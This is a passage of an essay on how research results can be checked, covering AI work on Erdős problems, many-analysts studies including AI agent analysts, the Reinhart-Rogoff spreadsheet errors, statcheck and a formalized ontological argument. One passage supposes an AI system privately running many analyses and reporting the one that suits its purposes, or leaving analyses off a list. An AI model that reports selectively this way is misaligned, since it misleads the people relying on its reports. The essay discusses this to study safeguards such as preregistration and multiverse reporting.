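Many of the best-known AI results in mathematics answer questions that people had already written down, such as those Erdős left. One reason is that a company can give a model thousands of written problems with almost the same instructions each time. OpenAI told its model in the prompt to solve the problem even if it was open. There is no comparable list of definitions that mathematics still lacks, and nobody could grade the answers if there were.

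Written problems also make it easier to find useful work in the existing literature. Bessis thinks that a huge number of unsolved problems in mathematics could be solved mostly with ideas that are already published, often in another subject. A mathematician may read a few hundred of the millions of papers in a career, while a language model can train on nearly all of them. Bessis himself discovered that the idea behind Definition 9.3 was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of algebra, and a language model might have found the resemblance before he did.

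In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had actually found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, had marked the problems "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. By August 2026 OpenAI's systems were doing more than finding existing solutions, but Scientific American reported that the key step in one of that month's results combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Combining old ideas is a contribution that people have won prizes for, but it depends less on inventing new concepts, which may be why problems of this kind were solved early.

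AI systems may be better at inventing concepts than their record suggests. After the first round of First Proof in February, the mathematician Daniel Litt observed that human authors often introduced useful new objects and terms as they worked, while the models usually continued to the end without doing so. That was a fair description of the systems he saw, but much stronger ones arrived within months. Companies have also tested problem-solving far more than the invention of definitions, which partly explains the gap in the record.

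Willison (2026) recounts that Tao imagines large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. That division may not last if models have begun to pose their own questions, as some mathematicians suspect happened with the October release. Mathematicians would have to see whether the answers help them with anything else to know whether such questions were worth asking.

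## How analysts reach different conclusions from the same data

Outside mathematics, researchers usually have to test a claim by analysing data. A computer can check every calculation in an analysis, but somebody first has to decide what to calculate. Many-analysts studies measure how much these decisions matter by comparing the answers that independent teams reach when given the same data and question.

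### From one question to hundreds of analyses

In the best-known study of this kind, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards, which send a player off the pitch, to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. They gave the teams records of 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain. The records listed how many matches each player had played under each of 3,147 referees, and how many red cards he had received from each. Two people had rated the players' skin tone on a five-point scale from photographs, though nearly a quarter of the players had no photograph.

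An analyst has to make at least six kinds of decision before a computer can calculate an answer. The table lists a few options for each that a careful analyst might defend.

| Decision | Possible options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand, the exact quantity to estimate | The gap between all dark- and light-skinned players, or the gap between players in the same position | 2 |
| Sample | All players with a photograph, or the same group without goalkeepers | 2 |
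| Measure of skin tone | The average rating, five separate levels, or a simple split into dark and light | 3 |
| Exclusions | Keep or drop players with unusually many red cards | 2 |
| Model | Three standard formulas for relating skin tone to red cards | 3 |
| Inference | Three ways of setting the margin of error when the same players and referees appear many times | 3 |

An analyst can combine any option in one row with any option in the others, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 216 analyses. The table leaves out most of the covariates, which are other characteristics of players and referees that an analysis can adjust for. Every team accounted for the number of games, and the teams together used 14 other covariates, such as age, height and club. An analyst can include or omit each of these 14, which gives 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations. Many would make little sense, but the 29 teams used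 21 different combinations.

A proof assistant could confirm that each of the 216 analyses computes its own formula correctly, even if half of them showed a difference and the other half did not.

### Twenty-nine answers about red cards

The organizers converted every team's result to an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference to the odds of a red card. Because red cards are rare, a ratio of 1.31 means the darkest-skinned players get about 31 percent more red cards than the lightest-skinned players over the same number of games.

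The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship, one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. No team found a significant negative relationship.

The full range of estimates makes the disagreement look worse than it was. Of the 29 estimates, 22 lay between 1.10 and 1.48, and the highest was very imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.11 to 78.66. The split between twenty teams and nine also depends on the cut-off for significance. One team's estimate of 1.03 counted as significant because its margin of error was tiny, while another's estimate of 1.12 did not. But a reader who had seen only one of these analyses, picked at random, would have had a 31 percent chance of reading that there was no clear relationship.

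Neither the teams' expertise nor the rated quality of their methods explained the spread in estimates. Silberzahn and colleagues grouped the teams by statistical training, teaching and publications. In the more expert group, 78 percent of teams found a significant effect, compared with 68 percent in the other group, and the estimates varied about as much within each group. The teams also rated one another's methods before they saw any results. The median estimate was 1.31 for highly rated methods and 1.28 for lower-rated ones. Specialists in each technique later checked the analyses for seven statistical problems, and their ratings did not predict the estimates either.

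The teams did not simply find what they expected. The team leaders' initial opinions had no significant relation to their eventual estimates, and by the end their opinions had moved towards their own results. With only 29 teams, such comparisons could miss a moderate effect, but they give no reason to think that better analysts would have agreed with each other.

### The same experiment in other fields

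Other researchers have since run larger studies on brain imaging (Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2020), immigration (Nate Breznau and colleagues, 2022), financial markets (Albert Menkveld and colleagues, 2024) and ecology (Elliot Gould and colleagues).

| Study | Question | Teams | How the answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botvinik-Nezer | Nine hypotheses about brain activity while people decide whether to gamble | 70 | On average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority verdict on a hypothesis |
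| Breznau | Whether immigration reduces public support for welfare policies | 73 | About 25 percent of estimates were significantly negative, 17 percent significantly positive, and the rest neither |
| Menkveld | Six hypotheses about trading in a futures market | 164 | The spread between teams was about as large as the ordinary margin of error |
| Gould | Whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, and whether grass cover affects eucalyptus seedlings | 174 | Most estimates for the chicks were negative but ranged from large to almost zero; about a third of those for the seedlings were significant, some in each direction |

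The immigration study shows how hard it is to trace a result back to the decisions behind it. Breznau's group coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95 percent of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. The results were not random, since rerunning a team's code should give the same number. The coded decisions may have predicted so little because the effect of one choice depends on the others.

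In the brain-imaging study, teams sometimes reached opposite conclusions even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar. Much of the disagreement therefore arose when teams turned their maps into yes-or-no answers. When the organizers combined the maps from all the teams, they found significant agreement about which regions were active.

Evidence is mixed on whether better analyses agree more closely. Menkveld's group found that results varied less among higher-rated work and after rounds of peer review, but in the ecology study reviewers' ratings did not predict which teams had unusual results.

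These studies might exaggerate the problem, because organizers who want to demonstrate disagreement may pick questions that invite it. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, reduced this risk by drawing a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They chose one claim from each study and had at least five independent analysts test it with the original data, which produced 504 new analyses in all.

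Of the new analyses, 74 percent reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24 percent found no effect or an unclear one, and 2 percent found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every new analyst agreed with the original. If each analyst had an independent 74 percent chance of agreeing, all five would agree for only about 22 percent of claims (0.74⁵). The actual figure of 34 percent suggests that some conclusions depend much less on the analyst's choices than others.

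The estimates agreed less well than the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread within a group. Only 34 percent of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original, and 57 percent fell within 0.20. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, averaging 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original studies. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, or the new analysts may have favoured ones that gave smaller effects.

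All the new analysts confirmed the original claim in 47 percent of the experiments and 27 percent of the observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens. Experimenters settle many questions before collecting data, for instance by assigning people to groups at random, which leaves analysts fewer decisions. Again, analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to reproduce the original result.

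The sample is biased because the organizers had to leave out studies whose data they could not get or whose published results they could not reproduce. The new analysts had also seen the original papers, which may have led some to stay closer to the original method and others to try something new.

### Whether the teams answered the same question

In a 2021 reanalysis, the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued that the red-card results differed because the teams had interpreted the research question differently and had therefore estimated different quantities. When Auspurg and Brüderl defined the quantity precisely and chose covariates by reasoning about cause and effect, the results varied only within a narrow range.

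A small example with invented figures shows how two correct analyses can differ in this way. Suppose defenders receive 6 red cards per 1,000 games and forwards receive 2, whatever their skin tone. Dark-skinned players play three-quarters of their games in defence and light-skinned players only a quarter. Per 1,000 games, the two groups then receive:

- Dark-skinned players: 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5
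- Light-skinned players: 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3

An analyst who compares players by skin colour alone finds that dark-skinned players get 67 percent more red cards, while one who also accounts for position finds no difference. The first result describes what happens to players, and the second comes closer to describing how referees treat them. But if coaches put dark-skinned players in defence because of prejudice, the second analysis would hide an injustice that somebody else might want to measure.

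As a remedy, Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart proposed in 2021 that researchers state their estimand before choosing a statistical model. The estimand is the quantity they want for each person or case, averaged over a specified population. A researcher studying referee bias might ask how much the chance of a red card would change if the same player had committed the same foul with lighter skin, and average this over every foul in the four leagues.

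The researcher must then connect that quantity to the available data. The football data do not record fouls, so the researcher would have to assume, for example, that players in the same position commit equally serious fouls whatever their skin tone. No calculation with these data can test that assumption. Silberzahn and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not reveal causes. After a long discussion, 78 percent of their analysts supported the conclusion that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown, more than supported any other conclusion.

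An estimand, the quantity a study aims to estimate, is the closest thing in empirical research to a formal specification. Either one can fail to capture the intended question, so an analysis of the wrong estimand is like a valid proof of a theorem that was formalized incorrectly.

Auspurg and Brüderl's criticism probably explains much of the spread in the football study, but the disagreement still matters because someone has to choose the estimand, and a hypothesis in a published paper is often a short sentence that could fit several. Aczel and colleagues consider this vagueness a plausible source of the variation they found, but they could not test it. A test would need teams to repeat the same task with more and more of the decisions made for them.

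### What happens when organizers fix the design

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025), 146 teams of economists and other researchers used a large American government survey to estimate how much eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed the chance that a person born in Mexico worked full-time. DACA is a programme that, from 2012, let some undocumented immigrants who had come to the United States as children work legally.

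Each team did the task three times. In the first round, the teams chose their own method. In the second, the organizers specified who was eligible and whom to compare them with. In the third, the organizers also supplied cleaned data, so every team started from the same people and the same definitions. The table gives more weight to precise estimates, and its first and third rows show the width of the middle half of the teams' answers.

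| | Free choice | Shared design | Shared design and clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimated effects, in percentage points | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Median effect, in percentage points | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Spread of sample sizes, in people | 295,187 | 29,144 | Almost 0 |
| Share of teams with a significant effect | 78% | 60% | 64% |

The shared design brought the sample sizes much closer together but moved the estimates slightly further apart. The main reason seems to be that many teams did not follow the design exactly. Huntington-Klein and Portner report that 20 to 25 percent of teams matched the definition of the eligible group in every detail, although the counts in one of their tables come to 47 of 145, or 32 percent. Teams that matched it tended to report larger effects, close to those most teams found in the third round.

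Many of the departures were tiny. The programme covered people who had arrived before their sixteenth birthday, but 21 teams also included those who arrived at 16. Another rule admitted military veterans who had not finished high school. Four teams selected people who were not veterans, probably because they mixed up two codes in the survey.

Clean data removed such slips, and the spread fell to its lowest level. But a few estimates were still far from the rest, ranging from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 65, and the drop in overall variance was not statistically significant. Some of these outliers may be reporting mistakes, because the organizers relied on the results the teams reported and did not check them against the code.

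The median effect also nearly doubled between the first round and the last, so the organizers' instructions changed the typical answer as well as the amount of agreement. One difference between the rounds was accidental, since the first instructions left out the rule about high school and veterans. A shared specification can make analysts agree, but they will agree just as closely if it contains a mistake. Huntington-Klein and Portner similarly warn that professional standards could reduce the variation around a wrong answer.

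Even in the later rounds, the teams disagreed about covariates. Their 435 submissions used 333 different sets, and 64 percent used a set that nobody else chose. In this case, the choice of covariates made little difference to the results. How a team handled a covariate seemed to matter more than whether the team included it. Teams that assumed a straight-line relationship between age and work found an average effect of 5.8 percentage points, while teams that gave each age its own baseline found an average of 2.4. These teams may have differed in other ways too, so the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of that choice.

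The type of model, the use of survey weights and the method for setting margins of error together explained 16 percent of the variation in estimates in the first round and 2 percent in the third. Peer review between rounds had no detectable effect, though teams did not have to revise their work and most chose not to. The two organizers separately analysed whether the researchers' backgrounds mattered. They picked different outcomes, methods and characteristics to study, but both concluded that background was a poor predictor of a team's estimate.

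### AI agents as analysts

Human teams take months to recruit and coordinate. AI agents can repeat an analysis thousands of times, and an experimenter can change one instruction while keeping everything else the same. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used agents built on four language models to test the red-card hypothesis, the hypothesis that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and the hypothesis that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

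Every agent received a precise estimand, so this experiment also tests Auspurg and Brüderl's explanation. For red cards, the estimand was the difference between dark- and light-skinned players in the probability of a red card after adjustment, but the agents chose what to adjust for. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303, rejecting those with invented results, the wrong estimand or other serious flaws.

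Estimates still differed among the runs that passed, and on television news they ranged from negative to positive. Stating the estimand is therefore not enough to produce agreement, at least among these agents. Much more detailed instructions can produce it. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study, the new estimates clustered around that team's result, even though the agents could depart from the method where they saw good reason.

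The experimenters also varied how they described the task. Telling some agents that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible made only a modest difference. They told other agents to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongest encouragement than with the most sceptical description, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. The auditor rejected 57 percent of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 21 percent of the sceptical ones. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the difference but did not remove it, so a user could steer the conclusion with analyses that each pass the audit.

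The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was itself one of the four language models it audited. Its verdicts depended on the standards in its instructions, and people would disagree about some of those standards too.

*When AI Analysts Disagree*, a pilot study from November 2026, reports that AI agents differed much as human teams do, although one might expect them to agree more because developers train them to give the best response. In the study, 150 agents running on Claude Code tested six hypotheses about the quality of a financial market, using data on trading in a large American share fund from 2015 to 2024. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or roughly $10 per agent.

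Much of that disagreement was between different models, each of which consistently chose particular measures. This makes agreement among AI analysts hard to interpret. A hundred copies of one model may give similar answers because they tend to choose the same measures, in which case a government that consulted all of them would learn little more than if it had consulted one.

Even a single model with unchanged settings can give different answers. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and found that results varied between runs of the same task, and that some of the variation came from how the models prepared the data. In one step, the code had to keep the first record of each kind, but if two records have the same date, which one comes first depends on how the program sorts them. The models wrote their code in a single attempt, so agents that can inspect and correct their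 work might do better.

### Which disagreements a machine could settle

Some of these differences are errors. A team that selected non-veterans had broken a written rule, and a program could detect this by comparing its sample with the rule. The same check would catch a team that included people who had arrived at 16. In the DACA study, a gatekeeper that rejected every sample that did not match the organizers' definition would have removed a known source of spread in the second round. But it would have enforced the incomplete rules of the first round just as strictly.

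When records share a date, the rule for choosing between them is incomplete, but no one has violated it. A machine can find such gaps by shuffling the records and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, a person has to decide which record should count, or judge the choice arbitrary and report both results.

A checker can't catch other mistakes without knowing how the data were collected. Several teams in the football study adjusted for a player's club or league. The data listed only his club and league when the organizers obtained the records, but his red cards came from his whole career. If he had recently moved from Spain to England, the cards he got in Spain would be counted under the English league. One analyst found that adjusting for club or league might explain some of the nonsignificant results. The organizers asked ten teams to rerun their analyses without it, but let each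 team decide which version to submit because the analysts still disagreed about whether the adjustment was defensible.

Some disagreements remain even when everyone understands the data and makes no mistakes. Competent analysts can differ over whether to adjust for a player's position, how to measure skin tone, or how to allow for repeated decisions by the same referee. More evidence would sometimes settle the matter. Detailed records of fouls, for example, would help analysts decide whether to adjust for position. In other cases the analysts are trying to answer different questions, and no amount of evidence would make one of them wrong.

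Suppose an AI system can release only outputs with valid proofs, and a government asks it whether a training scheme raised employment. The system could run all 216 analyses in private, submit the one that best suited its purposes, and prove that it had done the arithmetic correctly. Requiring it to commit to a method before it sees the data would prevent this kind of selection. But Silberzahn and colleagues point out that their 29 teams would still have disagreed if each had published its plan in advance, because the plans would have differed.

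Another remedy is to report every analysis, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. It produces claims that a machine can check, such as "The estimated effect is positive in all 216 analyses." If that is true, people who disagree about the right method can still agree about the direction of the estimate. They could all still be wrong if the analyses share a flaw, such as a faulty survey.

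Mixed results are harder to use. If 150 of the 216 analyses show a positive effect, the scheme does not necessarily have a 69 percent chance of having worked, because that share depends on which analyses are included. Suppose 72 of the 216 use a particular measure of employment and all 72 are positive. Someone who considers that measure unsound would remove them, leaving 78 positive results out of 144, or 54 percent.

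The list may also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their AI analysts' decisions into predefined categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. In one example, a decision that did not fit changed the conclusion. Even if a machine proves that a result holds for every analysis on a list, it cannot prove that the list includes every analysis a reasonable person would want to see. An AI system that also writes the list can influence the result by leaving analyses out.

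## Checking the calculations behind a published finding

Most people who rely on a published study see only one analysis and cannot ask a hundred other teams to repeat it. They can still ask whether the researchers did that analysis correctly. There are three levels of check:

1. **The reported numbers are consistent with one another.** If a paper says that 33 percent of 20 patients recovered, something is wrong, because 6 patients would be 30 percent and 7 would be 35 percent.
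2. **The data and code reproduce the result.** Somebody reruns the code to see whether it gives the published numbers, and compares it with the method in the paper.
3. **The result survives other reasonable choices.** Somebody analyses the same data in other ways that a competent researcher might defend.

The first two are mechanical if the researchers share their data and code and describe their method exactly. The third requires judgment, because competent analysts disagree about which choices are reasonable.

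### Growth in countries with high debt

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt". They sorted the years of each country's history into four groups by public debt as a share of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, they reported average annual growth of 4.1 percent when debt was below 30 percent of GDP, 2.8 percent in each of the two middle groups, and −0.1 percent when debt was above 90 percent.

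Many governments had borrowed heavily during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and politicians who wanted to cut spending cited the paper. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, described it as "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90 percent of GDP harms growth.

Three economists at the University of Massachusetts could not reproduce the figures from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website. In April 2013 they asked for the working spreadsheet and received it. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, identify four reasons why the average came out at −0.1 percent:

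- A formula covered 15 rows instead of 20, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded some years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand.
- They averaged each country's growth first and then gave every country equal weight, so one year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain.
- Someone had copied New Zealand's growth as −7.9 percent when it should have been −7.6.

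The table shows every country whose debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP at some point in the period.

| Country | Years above 90% | Growth in the original average (%) | Growth over all those years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | Left out | 3.8 |
| Belgium | 25 | Left out | 2.6 |
| Canada | 5 | Left out | 3.0 |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
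| Japan | 11 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New Zealand | 5 (1 used) | −7.9 | 2.6 |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| United States | 4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The seven figures in the third column add up to −0.5. Dividing by seven gives −0.07, which rounds to the published −0.1.

### What a perfect spreadsheet would have shown

Correcting the two spreadsheet errors changes New Zealand's figure to −7.6 and adds Belgium. Australia and Canada are still missing, because Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded every high-debt year for both countries. The eight figures now add up to 2.4, so the average is 0.3 percent. The other corrections have a much larger effect.

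| Corrections | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| None (as published) | −0.1% |
| Spreadsheet slips | 0.3% |
| Spreadsheet slips and excluded years | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet slips and country weighting | 1.9% |
| All of them | 2.2% |

A perfect check of the spreadsheet would therefore have closed 0.4 percentage points of the 2.3-point gap between the published and recalculated figures, or about 17 percent. The remaining 1.9 points came from the excluded years and the weighting. There is no single correct way to divide them between the two, because changing the weighting adds 1.6 points before the missing years are restored but only 0.3 afterward.

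Restoring the omitted years and weighting every year equally each remove most of the distortion, so making both corrections adds little. The reason is New Zealand, whose economy shrank by 7.6 percent in 1951, the only year of high debt that Reinhart and Rogoff kept for the country. Restoring its other four high-debt years raises its average growth to 2.6 percent. Weighting every year equally keeps 1951 in the data but counts it as one of 96 yearly observations instead of as one of eight countries.

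Rerunning the spreadsheet would not have revealed the faulty formula, because the result would again have been roughly −0.1 percent. A program could have caught the mistake if somebody had given it the rule "average every country on the list". Nobody would have objected to that rule, but economists would have argued over one that specified which years to exclude or how much weight to give each country.

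A consistency check would have found a different problem. For debt between 60 and 90 percent of GDP, a bar chart showed average growth of about 3.4 percent, while an appendix gave 2.8 percent. But both gave −0.1 percent for the highest debt group, so the check would have missed the error in the most important number.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's reply

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the faulty formula on the day they received the criticism. In their first response, which appears in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they said the error did not significantly affect their central message. They rejected the other two charges in *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013).

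Reinhart and Rogoff said that historical data require constant judgments and that problems with the New Zealand figures had contributed to the low average. They had also left out Spain in the 1960s because their sources disagreed, although its low debt and growth of more than 6 percent a year would have strengthened their case. That is some evidence that they did not pick data to suit their conclusion. But Herndon and colleagues point out that they kept the United States for the same postwar years in which they dropped Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The American economy shrank in three of those four years.

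In *Reinhart-Rogoff data problems*, on Econbrowser, the economist James Hamilton defends the weighting. If growth at high debt has the same expected value in every country, an analyst should pool all the years, and Greece's 19 years should count for much more than America's four. If each country has its own expected value and the aim is to estimate growth in a typical country, it makes sense to average each country's years first. Even then, Hamilton adds, the best estimate would give Greece somewhat more weight than the United States, because an average over 19 years is more precise than one over four.

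Rogoff (2013) says in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* that weighting countries equally is normal in international finance. It limits the influence of errors in any one country's data and accounts for the similarity between growth in one year and the next. Herndon and colleagues accept that the second point could justify giving Britain less than 19 times New Zealand's weight. Equal weighting is legitimate, but it was a poor choice for data in which one country had a single, disastrous year.

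Reinhart and Rogoff also said that they had always emphasized the median, or middle value, which extreme years affect less than the mean. They had claimed that median growth was about one percentage point lower when debt was above 90 percent. That difference also depends on the data for New Zealand. In *Errata* (2013), they corrected the formula, restored two of New Zealand's missing years and repeated the calculation with two sources for the country's growth. Median growth above 90 percent was lower than in the next-highest debt group by 1.0 point with one source and 0.4 points with the other. Mean growth above 90 percent was 1.0 percent with the first source and 2.0 percent with the second.

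The sources differ on whether a boom in New Zealand and the slump that followed happened in 1950 and 1951 or a year later. Reinhart and Rogoff wrote that the correct dates were not obvious, although Rogoff later said the first source probably contained a transcription error. Someone would have to study the country's economic history to settle the question, because the formulas work equally well with either set of dates.

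Even the critics' figure of 2.2 percent is one percentage point below the 3.2 percent they calculate for the group with slightly less debt. The critics deny that growth drops sharply when debt reaches 90 percent of GDP, and Reinhart and Rogoff say they never claimed it does. None of these averages shows that debt slows growth. Recessions reduce tax revenue and push governments to borrow, so slow growth also causes debt.

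### Checking a quarter of a million results

Errors in published numbers are common. Psychologists often report a statistical test in a standard form such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The 2.0 measures how far the result is from what one would expect with no real effect, and the 28 reflects the sample size. Together they determine the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

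A free program called statcheck finds these reports in an article, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the published one. In the example, a value of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict the report. But the authors may have rounded a number between 1.95 and 2.05, which could give a p-value as low as 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It could read 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. In 49.6 percent of those 16,695 articles, at least one p-value did not match the other numbers reported with it. In 12.9 percent, a mismatch changed whether a result counted as significant. Only 1.4 percent of individual p-values had such a serious mismatch, but the share of articles affected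 is higher because an article typically reports about eleven p-values.

Serious errors were also more common among results that authors had reported as significant (1.56 percent) than among the others (0.97 percent). Some authors may have rounded a p-value down on purpose, and others may have checked a result less carefully when they expected it. Journals may also have preferred papers whose errors made a result look significant.

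Statcheck also raises false alarms. Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. It detected only about two-thirds of the results, mainly because it skips results that are in tables or reported in a nonstandard form. Of the 56 results it flagged, 11 were correct p-values that had been adjusted for multiple tests. Another 11 were reported as "p = .000", which cannot be exactly true but which the human checkers had accepted. The share of false alarms was therefore 20 or 39 percent, depending on whether the second group is counted as false alarms.

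Even when statcheck correctly flags an inconsistency, a person still has to work out which number is wrong. If somebody typed 1.203 instead of 12.03, the p-value may be right and the conclusion sound. Statcheck also could not have checked Reinhart and Rogoff's table of averages, which contains no significance tests.

### Rerunning 110 papers

Rerunning the code takes more effort. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check published work, organized teams to test 79 economics papers and 31 political science papers from leading journals. Using the original data and code, the teams reproduced 85 percent of the published results, according to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). The rest failed because material was missing, the code did not run, or it gave different numbers.

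The teams also read the code, and in about 25 percent of the papers they found errors more serious than minor problems such as a missing software package. Some papers had large numbers of duplicated observations, and others had code that wrongly labelled people as having received the treatment under study. Code with errors can still reproduce the published results, as Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have done. The true error rate is probably higher than 25 percent, because only about 30 percent of the papers came with the raw data and the code that prepared it.

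The teams then tried other methods on the same data. Of the originally significant estimates, 72 percent stayed significant and in the same direction. The figure was 78 percent when a team changed how it measured the suspected cause, but only 45 percent when it changed how it measured the outcome. More experienced teams found less robust results, perhaps because they knew better where to look for weaknesses.

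These teams chose their own alternatives, so the 72 percent depends on their judgment about what was worth trying. The original authors could respond to the reports, and some disagreement remained in 23 percent of cases. The papers came from journals that require authors to share data and code, and most of these journals employ an editor to enforce the rule. The reproduction rate is therefore likely to be lower elsewhere.

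### Using language models to look for errors

The teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper, which is too long to spend checking most published papers. Language models could do some of this work much faster. Unlike statcheck, they can read tables and ordinary prose, and they can compare a paper's description of its method with the code.

The usefulness of such a system would depend on its false alarms. Suppose it checks 1,000 papers, of which 250 contain a coding error. If it catches 60 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 750 (both rates are invented), it produces 150 correct flags and 75 false ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. Of the 775 papers without a flag, 100 contain an error, so a paper that passes still has a 13 percent chance of containing one, compared with 25 percent before the check.

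False alarms matter less when a flag is easy to check. If a language model flags a formula as stopping five rows too early, anyone can look at the formula, correct it and recalculate without trusting the model. But if it flags the weight an author gave New Zealand as too high, a person has to judge the argument.

### Deciding whether to act on a finding

Suppose a finance minister in 2012 had insisted on a perfect check of the debt spreadsheet before cutting spending. She would have learned that average growth at high debt was 0.3 percent, not −0.1 percent. Growth in the lower-debt groups was around 3 percent or more, so she would probably have made the same decision. She would have needed to see how much the high-debt average depended on one year in New Zealand to change her mind.

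A proof-only AI system could leave the minister in the same position, because it could give a valid proof that the answer is 0.3, 1.9 or 2.2 percent, depending on which years it excluded and how it weighted the countries. Before acting on the answer, she should ask for those alternatives and the reason for each exclusion.

She could ask much better questions if she had the data and code. The original paper did not mention that its authors had excluded the early postwar years for three countries, and Herndon and colleagues could identify the exclusions only once they had the spreadsheet. Sharing data and code for a mechanical check also lets readers see choices that cannot be judged mechanically.

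Checking a calculation can also end part of an argument quickly. Less than three weeks after the criticism appeared, Reinhart and Rogoff published their own correction of the formula and got 0.3 percent, the same figure as their critics, but Rogoff was still defending the weighting in October.

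## Formalizing an argument and what happens to its premises

Philosophers, economic theorists and lawyers sometimes argue without data, from reasonable-sounding premises to a conclusion that people care about. Once such an argument is formalized, a proof assistant can check every step and list the premises the proof used, and related programs can search those premises for contradictions. If the argument is valid, anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise they reject, but the software cannot determine whether that premise is true.

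### Gödel's argument for the existence of God

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel showed his colleague Dana Scott a sketch of a proof that God exists, and asked him to keep it confidential. Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, which still embarrasses him (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025, *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*). In 2013 Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo announced that they had formalized Scott's version (*Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*).

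They first had to choose a logic. The argument is about possibility and necessity, which logicians usually analyse using possible worlds, or ways things could have been. A statement is necessary in a world if it is true in every world "accessible" from that world, and possible if it is true in at least one of them. Philosophers had mostly discussed Gödel's argument in a logic called S5, which makes three assumptions about accessibility, and some had criticized the argument for needing such a strong logic.

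Scott's version does not define "positive". It has five axioms about how positive properties behave.

| Short name | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Opposites | Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive |
| Inheritance | Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive |
| God-likeness | Being God-like is positive |
| Permanence | A positive property is necessarily positive |
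| Existence | Necessary existence is positive |

There are also three definitions. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. An essence of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every positive property could belong to something. A property that nothing could have would imply every other property, since there could be no counterexample. It would therefore imply its own negation. By Inheritance the negation would be positive too, which Opposites forbids.
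2. Being God-like is positive, so a God-like being is possible.
3. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Such a being has only positive properties, because if it had any other property, the negation would be positive and the being would have that as well. By Permanence, these properties are also positive in every accessible world, so any God-like being there has them too.
4. A God-like being has necessary existence, since that is positive. If there is a God-like being in one world, there is therefore one in every world accessible from it.
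5. By step 2, there is a God-like being in some world accessible from ours. If our world is also accessible from that one, step 4 puts a God-like being in our world, and then in every world accessible from ours.

Only the last step assumes anything about accessibility, and it needs just one of S5's three assumptions, that accessibility runs both ways. In *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo conclude that the criticism of S5 is "provably pointless". That goes slightly too far, because a critic may object to two-way accessibility. The conclusion does not follow without that assumption. A model finder, a program that looks for counterexamples, found one with two worlds.

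### A contradiction that people had missed

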